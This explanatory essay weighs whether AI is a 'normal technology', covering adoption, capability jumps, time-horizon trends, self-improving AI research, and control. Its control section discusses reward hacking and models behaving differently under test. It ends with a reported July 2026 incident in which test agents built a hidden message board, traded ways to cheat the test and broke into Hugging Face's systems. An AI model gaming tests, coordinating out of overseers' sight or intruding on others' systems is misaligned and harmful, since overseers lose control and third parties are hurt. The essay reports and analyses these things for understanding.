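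Mounk asked what would stop AI from taking over the other two layers within three, five or ten years, perhaps in new companies designed around it. Narayanan answered that somebody has to be accountable for the result, and that deciding and delivering have, if anything, expanded to fill the time saved on coding. This fairly describes software work so far. But the formula gives a small gain only while two thirds of the work stays at human speed. If AI made all three layers ten times as fast, the whole project would be ten times as fast. So the pace of adaptation depends partly on what models can do, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects however quickly models improve.

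### Watching the fastest adopters

The most detailed reply to the essay is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a rapid rise to superintelligence. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious adopters, whereas the boldest will set the pace of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor examined about fifty uses of software to predict how individuals would behave, such as whether a prisoner would offend again. Most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. They thought safety was a major reason for this, pointing to a sepsis detection tool that did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases once hospitals used it. Alexander and his colleagues answer that such tools date from the 2010s. They argue that a hospital needed meetings, millions of dollars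 and training sessions to adopt one, while a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures measure different things, and "clinical decisions" can range from checking a dose to choosing a treatment. Neither figure shows how often a chatbot's answer changed a doctor's mind.

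The AI Futures Project also doubts that electricity is the right comparison. A language model is general, and people can talk to it much as a lawyer talks to a paralegal, so it fits easily into existing work, which explains why early adoption was so quick. But the first big electric motors also fitted easily into existing work, and they changed little until owners rebuilt the factories. The comparison would fail more seriously if AI could replace the paralegal and then reorganise the office, which no electric motor could do.

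Another reply is that a few adopters may matter more than everyone else. The *AI 2027* group cares most about AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has expert users, little regulation and strong reasons to try its own latest model, so it faces few of the usual barriers to adoption. Time spent with a model is also a poor measure of its influence on a government, because a single conversation could shape a policy. The group mentions a suspicion, which the American government denied, that officials took the formula for the 2025 tariffs from a chatbot.

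Some harms do not require wide adoption. A new medicine does little good until many doctors prescribe it, but a small group that used a model to help design a dangerous pathogen could hurt people who had never used a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when they develop it, but the agents that broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026 did so during tests. Giving an agent tools and internet access could reasonably be called deployment. However, a developer can do that internally in an afternoon, so the decades that hospitals and factories need to adapt offer no protection from it. For such risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning that societies should prepare to absorb shocks they cannot predict. That advice makes sense whether or not adoption is slow.

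### Narayanan's condition

The deepest disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems so capable that today's limits no longer apply. It expects progress to be steep but continuous, and compares the curve to the face of Mount Everest.

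In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that their framework would hold even then, because many limits on AI lie outside the systems themselves. Narayanan later gave the example of a new cancer drug, which may need trials with thousands of people that last ten to fifteen years, no matter how capable the model that designed it. For the same reason, he and Kapoor deny that reaching some level of general ability would immediately transform the economy. Narayanan argues that self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence need separate names, and that none of them guarantees any of the others.

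Yet according to a footnote in the guide, the whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. In the ICML keynote, Narayanan made this reservation part of his main claim. He called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave self-improvement as his example. He still doubted that anything a company did in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

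These positions are hard to combine. If limits outside the laboratory hold whatever happens inside it, self-improvement should be no special threat to the framework. Narayanan may mean only that he expects the limits to hold but could be mistaken, which would be sensible. In that case, the history of factories cannot settle his argument with the *AI 2027* group, who can accept all of David's figures and still expect the next decade to be different. The cancer drug is a better test because it lets us consider which obstacles would remain if the model were far more capable. People's bodies would still take time to respond to a treatment, but paperwork might not take as long. Alexander and his colleagues expect a superintelligent system to be good at persuading officials to cut it.

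### Objections to the word "normal"

Mounk agrees with Narayanan that the changes will take decades, but told him that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". He wanted to separate the speed of a change from its eventual size. A third question is what kind of thing AI is. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers AI systems that might be conscious, humanlike workers. Societies would have to decide whether to free them and give them legal rights, which would be a new problem even if such systems spread slowly. Evidence of slow adoption mainly supports the claim that institutions have time to cope. It does not rule out a jump in capability, and it can't show that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity.

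The education writer Audrey Watters objects to the word "normal" for political reasons. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, remarks she gave in November 2026, Watters (2026) argues that the word carries a story in which technology always moves in one direction, which people call progress. She cites the historian David Noble, who held that engineers serve the interests of the owners and government agencies that make their work possible. She also asks what changed after Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, and suggests that society may simply have got used to false claims about AI.

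Part of Watters's criticism is unfair. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly deny that technology determines its own course, and they reject the claim that AI is mundane, which Watters attributes to them. Narayanan also thinks that a future in which AI systems own companies and fire people would be a catastrophe even if the systems behaved as intended, and he wants politics to prevent it. But Watters is right that the framework leans towards adoption. Narayanan's slides advise governments to promote diffusion, and in the four stages, a school that decides after careful thought to keep AI out of its classrooms counts only as a cause of delay.

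## Capability: trends, jumps and AI that improves AI

Hospitals and law firms may need decades to reorganise around AI, but the models could improve much faster. Narayanan expects his framework to hold only as long as there is no discontinuity. One can start by asking how often other technologies have made such jumps.

### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts examined 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the length of bridges and the highest temperature at which a material superconducts. For each new record, the group calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend it arrived. Grace then judged whether that trend was clear enough for the record to stand out and, if so, called the jump robust. This check matters because a record in a sparse series can land a century ahead of the fitted curve by chance, especially when the series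 has only one figure per century.

Twenty of the 38 trends had a jump of at least ten years, and twelve had a robust jump of at least a century. Ten events caused all the robust large jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor.

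AI Impacts treats 12 out of 38 as an upper limit because it had picked trends that looked likely to jump. Neither of its two AI trends jumped. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped set off the current wave of AI research, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

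On average, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a robust large jump in any given year. Even at that rate, someone who followed fifty unrelated measures for ten years would have roughly a 40% chance of seeing one. There are far more than fifty AI benchmarks, so a large jump on one would be weak evidence that AI is unusual. A jump on a measure named in advance would be much stronger evidence.

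Jumps were also more common on narrow measures. Sixteen of the trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these averaged 4.6 jumps each, including jumps that were not robust. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7.

Grace also found that in fourteen of the fifteen trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, at least one such change coincided with a jump, though she warns that she checked this only quickly. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, but rose by 5.7 degrees a year after the ceramic superconductor appeared. If this pattern holds for AI, a jump is likely to be followed by more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace.

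### Reasons to expect a jump near human-level AI

AI Impacts also reviewed the arguments that AI is unusually likely to jump, since a low base rate would mean little if they were right. It found most of them weak but called the question open. It wrote the review between 2018 and 2020, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years, so the base rate it relied on was probably too low.

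One argument for sudden jumps in AI capability comes from human evolution. People and chimpanzees separated recently by evolutionary standards, yet only people build cities, so perhaps minds become far more powerful once they pass some point. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for physics or engineering, so the gap in those skills is weak evidence of how they would grow if someone were trying to improve them. AI researchers are trying, and would presumably build systems somewhat worse than people at physics before they build better ones. People may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them share inventions, rather than to cleverer individual brains.

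Another argument is that intelligence may rest on one simple idea, so whoever finds it will leap ahead. But people have discovered many simple and valuable things, and large jumps are still rare.

Copying an AI system can amplify a jump in capability that has already happened, but it doesn't create one. Once a company has trained one system that can do a person's job, it can run thousands of copies. AI Impacts compares this with a new audio player, which spreads to millions of computers but replaces a slightly worse player on each one. The comparison fits 2026 fairly well, since a new model usually replaces one that is a few months old.

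Some people expect usefulness to jump when steady technical progress crosses a threshold, but AI Impacts argues that value for money may not jump with it. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful just above a certain bullet speed. Manufacturers who knew this would spend nearly a hundred times more to reach that speed, and the higher price of the guns would offset most of the gain for buyers. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since they were not clearly a cheaper explosive. However, the argument only works if manufacturers know where the threshold is, and AI developers often don't.

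AI Impacts points out a gap in its own reply about uneven skills. If a system has to do a whole job alone before one of its strengths becomes useful, that strength could arrive all at once. For example, by the time a car can drive safely everywhere, it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. People usually benefit from such a strength earlier by using the machine as an aid, as drivers did with navigation software, but a human driver can't use a computer's speed in this way.

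Several of these replies use the same reasoning: jumps are rare, so the proposed cause must not produce many of them. This is reasonable when the argument would apply equally to audio players and guns. It is weaker against the claim that AI will improve itself, because those earlier technologies did not improve themselves.

### How long a task can a model complete?

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each of its tasks, most of which involve software. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a logistic curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of completing it:

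chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, k sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If h is four hours and k is 1, the model completes 50% of four-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, and the model itself may work for only a few minutes.

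| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

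The first four figures come from January 2026. In March, METR corrected recent values downward by up to 20%, but this hardly affects the trend of about eight doublings in three years.

The speed of the trend depends on the starting date. Over the full series since 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days, a rate that would multiply it by 3.6 in a year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which would multiply the horizon by 17 in a year. Later readings by Anthropic and others put it at about four months, which would multiply the horizon by 8.

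Some of the acceleration comes from METR's change of tasks. On the older tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

The same proportional gain in time horizon can also be easier or harder for a model, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people thirty minutes are hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Frontier models moved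 through this easier range between 2023 and early 2025, around the time their horizons seemed to start doubling faster. This range probably isn't the whole explanation for the speed-up, because horizons continued to grow quickly on the harder tasks beyond it.

Another explanation is that developers changed how they train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the ones it gets right, at first used a small share of companies' computing power, so they could increase it much faster than their total computing power. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that it has recently grown about tenfold a year, and argues that this growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once the share is large. A company that has raised the share from 1% to 10% can raise it tenfold only once more, to 100%.

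By early 2026 the best models were too capable for METR's test to measure reliably. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May, so "at least 16 hours" could mean either a modest gain or a very large one. In November METR published new results that added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that the models were weaker on tasks that require judgement.

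None of this could easily count as a jump by AI Impacts' standard, which requires ten years of progress at once. At the long-run growth rate of 3.6 times a year, that would be a sudden gain of about 400,000 times, enough to take a model from one-hour tasks to tasks that would occupy a full-time worker for two centuries.

### A steady index and a leap on one test

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows steadier progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, which reduces the effect of any one of them. The best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 142.3 in December 2024 (o1), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch found that since April 2024 the top score had risen by about 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra it rose by about 16 points a year, so the pace has hardly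 changed.

Steady growth on this index still means exponential growth in time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that each five-point gain corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months, which matches the later readings of METR's trend.

ARC-AGI-3 looks completely different. It consists of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions, by trying things and working out the rules. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported these best scores:

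| Date | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The score went from almost nothing to well over half in under six months, while the Epoch index rose at its usual rate. The last column treats the score as a simple success rate and shows a steadier rise, with the odds roughly tripling each month both from March to July and from July to September. Three points can't establish a trend, and tripling every month is still very fast, but they do show that the same results can look like a sudden jump on one scale and a steadier rise on another.

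Tasks with many steps can produce such a jump. Suppose a puzzle takes twenty steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves the puzzle about 1% of the time (0.8^20). At 98% per step, it solves it 67% of the time. Someone who records only finished puzzles would see almost no successes for years and then a sudden rise, even though the model had been getting better at individual steps all along.

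Grace describes the same thing in the history of flight. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged a few years later, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes became faster and flew farther over the next sixteen years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when Alcock and Brown's flight raised it in one step to about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

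She thinks people could have predicted some of these jumps. A missile without power for most of its flight must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Anyone plotting the range of rockets could have seen that the speed record for delivering a weapon would leap once rockets could fly that far. AI developers could predict jumps in the same way by recording how many steps a model completes, as well as how many puzzles it finishes.

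The software around a model also affects its score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with a version that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. Comparing March's 0.50% with September's 99.9% would therefore mix progress in models with a change in software.

A better candidate for a real jump is how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning first. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier study by the same team, using data up to April 2026, predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 by the end of the decade. Astra came five months after that data ended and was about three years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the test tasks, and the true figure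 could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. But Britain's AI Security Institute reached a similar figure, 30 minutes, using only mathematics.

### A model of AI that improves AI

Recursive self-improvement is the argument for a break that is hardest to settle from the history of other technologies. In AI Impacts' version, each improvement makes the next a little easier and quicker. Progress could soon look like a jump, though strictly it wouldn't be one, because each step is only slightly faster than the last. The group replied that positive feedback is common but very rarely goes fast or far enough to take over. It said it would take the argument more seriously if someone produced a quantitative model that implied very fast growth.

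A simple model shows what the answer depends on. Let A be the level of AI technology and R the research effort that goes into it:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually less than 1, because when the number of researchers doubles, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy discoveries run out.

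While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies can hire. If AI does all of it, research effort rises with the level of AI. The simplest assumption is R = A, which gives:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, meaning the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty. If β is greater, AI that improves AI still makes progress, but more and more slowly. Each case in the table starts at a growth rate that would double A in a year if it stayed constant.

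| λ − β | Growth rate once A has risen eightfold | Time to rise eightfold | Time to rise a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 1.23 times the starting rate | 2.7 years | 7.2 years |
| 0 | The same | 3 years | 10 years |
| −0.1 | 0.81 times the starting rate | 3.3 years | 14.4 years |

After an eightfold rise, the top and bottom cases are less than eight months apart, a gap that ordinary noise in the data could hide. But at 14.4 years, when A has risen a thousandfold in the bottom case, the formula for the top case gives infinity. Two people who disagree slightly about λ or β could therefore agree about every benchmark result so far and still expect very different futures.

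Nothing real becomes infinite, so a curve that heads there must eventually stop fitting, though a great deal can happen before it does. The size of the Royal Navy's largest ships followed such a curve for two centuries, and by the 1860s the curve was close to predicting ships of unlimited size. Grace found that apparently nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

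The assumption that R = A is also optimistic, because research needs chips for experiments and people to decide which experiments to run. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so that growth would accelerate if R = A. If the need for chips and people means that research effort rises only with the square root of A, the exponent becomes 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, and growth slows.

Even a large speed-up does not show whether λ is greater than β. A company that gives all its researchers a tool that doubles their output will move faster from then on, but it will keep accelerating only if the tool improves quickly enough to overcome the growing difficulty. To see whether self-improvement is causing sustained acceleration, researchers would need to measure the speed-up over several years and account for spending on staff and chips.

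### How much faster is Anthropic moving?

Anthropic has published several signs that AI speeds up its research. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In September it added an automation index, which found that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. All these figures are self-reported, and Anthropic produced the index ratings with its own models. It had not at that point found a sustained doubling of its pace.

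METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It had access to results for unreleased models, which outsiders almost never see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. As The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains, most of this research is still done by people using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working on its own would soon do more of it.

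The estimate changes a good deal with the method:

| What it compares | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's released models, in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's estimate with unreleased models included | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's results with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's result when it includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
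| Employees' opinions of their own productivity with the newest model | About 12 times |

The employees' figure is the least useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered it very weak evidence, because staff gave it with little effort in informal Slack polls and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey in May for its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them.

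The figure of 1.4 deserves more attention than it got. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) mentions it among the limitations, and Naam suggests it may reflect Anthropic catching up after being behind. Suppose the industry's best models gain 15 points a year, and a company that starts ten points behind catches up in a year. The company gains 25 points, or 1.7 times the industry's pace, even though the frontier has not sped up. This explanation would also fit the Epoch index, which shows no recent acceleration.

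But the Epoch index covers only released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi grants that the public models alone could be read as a single step at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace afterwards, but he argues that the unreleased models rule this out. If he is right, public indexes should show the acceleration once companies release models of that strength. He also notes that METR's team had not expected to find so much.

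METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, with wide uncertainty, and thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, this implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also says that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

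Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, as replying that explaining the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping.

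His reason for secrecy is plausible, but the company was about to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably welcome news that it was speeding up. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR's estimate is therefore better evidence than the company's own figures, but readers have to take much of it on trust.

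METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and said it was not confident. In the model's terms, METR saw no sign of a steep rise in β, but it did not measure β.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, which suggests that such warnings can be hard to recognise even for people who have the data.

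### Research tasks outside the benchmarks

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark. Reinforcement learning works best on the same tasks, because it requires checking whether each attempt succeeded. So the abilities that are easiest to train are also the easiest to measure, and a model may look more capable on tests than it is at a job where nobody knows the right answer.

The results of METR's November tasks support this. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised.

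OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself. People still directed the work and had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

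Naam argues that benchmarks badly overstate what models can do, based on OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. He estimates that models completed 80% of real tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the Epoch index to METR's scale give time horizons 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

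The gap is smaller than it looks, because METR measures how long generally skilled programmers take, and an expert in the particular field may be up to ten times as fast. Even so, a factor of three or four remains unexplained. Naam had to adjust OpenAI's number himself to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Researchers who trust a model more will also give it harder problems, which could hold down its measured success even as it improves. Naam's figures are good evidence of how much AI helps at present, but weaker evidence of how fast it is improving.

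*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports a more direct test. AI agents were given the research questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors read the results and rejected both. Two cases are too few to support a general claim, but the failure is consistent with METR's finding that models program better than they judge what is worth doing.

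How much this weakness slows self-improvement depends on how research works. If most of the effort goes into writing code and running experiments, a person with good judgement could direct hundreds of agents, and progress could accelerate for years before anyone automated the judgement. If the main difficulty is knowing which experiments to run, hundreds of agents would mostly produce results that nobody needs. Narayanan leans towards the second view because he thinks researchers already slow themselves down by crowding around popular ideas. Agents trained on much the same text might do this even more, although they could also make it easier to try ideas that nobody else has time for.

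## Control: what is new about systems that act on their own

Someone who directs hundreds of agents also has to keep them to their instructions and stop them if they stray. Many people who see frontier AI as a break with earlier technology worry more about this than about how capable the models are. But people were complaining that technology had escaped their control long before AI agents existed, and they often had good reason.

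### Losing control without AI

Langdon Winner examined this fear in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took it seriously without believing that machines had wills of their own. He argued that a large technical system works only under certain conditions, which people end up supplying. He called it "reverse adaptation" when people change their aims to suit the means they already have. For instance, an electricity company that has to pay for a new power station may spend money persuading customers to use more electricity.

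Winner also reread *Frankenstein* and thought Victor Frankenstein's great fault was to make a creature and then run away from it, without considering how it would live among people. He suggested that people disconnect parts of their technical systems for a while to find out what they had come to depend on. This would be far easier for a hospital to try with a model that drafts its letters than for a city to try with its roads.

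In Winner's examples the machinery mostly does what its designers intended, and people lose control because of how they organise themselves around it. The sociologist Charles Perrow focused more on machinery that goes wrong. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

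Perrow argued that systems with two features will have such accidents however careful their staff are. The first is complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see or understand in time. The second is tight coupling, in which each step follows the last so quickly, and with so little slack, that trouble spreads before anyone can contain it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow called accidents in such systems "normal" because they result from how the system is built, though they may be rare.

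Adding safety devices may not help, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Perrow also saw a dilemma for managers when a system is both complex and tightly coupled, because complexity requires people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling requires staff who follow central rules immediately.

Andrew Hopkins objected in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's two conditions, complexity and tight coupling, are too vague to measure. After any disaster, it is easy to say that the system must have had both. One can guard against this by asking what the operators could have known at the time, and how long they had to act on it.

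### Twenty minutes on the futures market

The American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010 meets both conditions. The federal securities and futures regulators reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2.32 that afternoon a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The company used a program that set its rate of sale at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

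That rule treats heavy trading as a sign that the market can absorb more sales. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought many of the contracts and then began reselling them, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund company's program did not distinguish this trading from real demand. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, a program set to 9% raises its sales from 900 a minute to 4,500, even if the same contracts are being traded back and forth.

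The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. Prices fell so fast that the exchange's software halted futures trading for five seconds at 2.45. Prices began to recover when trading resumed, but the trouble had already spread to individual shares, where many automated traders had withdrawn. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices that differed by at least 60% from those of moments before, some at a penny and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled these trades, and most prices were back to normal by about three o'clock.

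The regulators' account may be incomplete. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the same market, including on that day, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing orders he meant to cancel. Still, each program followed a rule that somebody had written, and the explanation does not require any of them to have wanted anything. Regulators responded by extending automatic pauses to individual shares. This is a strong case for continuity, because programs acting together had already become too fast for people to supervise directly, and ordinary engineering offered a partial remedy.

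### Five claims about what is new

Developers train a model instead of designing it line by line, so they cannot find the line responsible when it misbehaves. This is the weakest of the five claims about a difference in kind, because breeders have always worked this way. They choose animals by results and often get traits they did not choose, such as breathing trouble in dogs bred for flat faces. Spam filters also learned from examples.

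Developers also cannot fully read a model's reasoning. This problem is not unique to AI. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and employers cannot look inside an employee's mind. AI agents are easier to study in one way, because they write out much of their reasoning as they work and investigators can read it afterwards. But this written reasoning is an incomplete record of what happens inside the model, and recent models can do more and more without writing their reasoning out.

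A model may also pursue a goal by means that nobody specified. When a system finds an unintended way to earn its reward, AI researchers call it reward hacking. About ten years ago, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. People do similar things. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, may have opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. AI systems now have a wider range of means. The game program could only steer a boat, but an agent with tools can write software and use other people's computers.

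The fourth claim is that models may behave differently when someone is testing them. Volkswagen's diesel cars did this until 2015, using software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. But engineers wrote that software on purpose, and courts could punish the company for it. A model can learn to do the same in training without anyone intending it. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a bridge, which behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

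Finally, developers can copy models, and the copies can coordinate. This claim has the best case for being new. In 1988 a program by the student Robert Morris copied itself onto thousands of computers, apparently faster than he had meant it to, but the copies could do only what Morris had written. Companies and armies can coordinate in ways nobody planned, but they have to recruit and train each member. Copies of a capable model start with the same skills and can divide up a job within minutes.

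Copying also makes rare behavior matter more. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would leave notes for other agents when it got stuck. A company that runs ten agents has a 0.1% chance of having at least one that does this, while a company that runs 20,000 has an 86% chance. Even one such agent can influence the others if they read its notes.

Each claim has some precedent, so the strongest argument is that the combination is new. We control employees through law, wages and conscience, and a plot that needs hundreds of people gives each of them a chance to refuse or tell someone. We control ordinary software by knowing fairly well what it can do. An agent is less predictable than ordinary software and can be as easy to copy, so neither set of controls quite fits it.

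### What happened in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. It tried to isolate the agents from the internet and, mostly, from each other. Most of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible.

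Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages on an internal service meant only for supplying software. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They traded ways to cheat on the test and gave each other work. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

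The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's working systems between 11 and 13 July and copied some private code. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five data sets that seemed related to tests of this kind.

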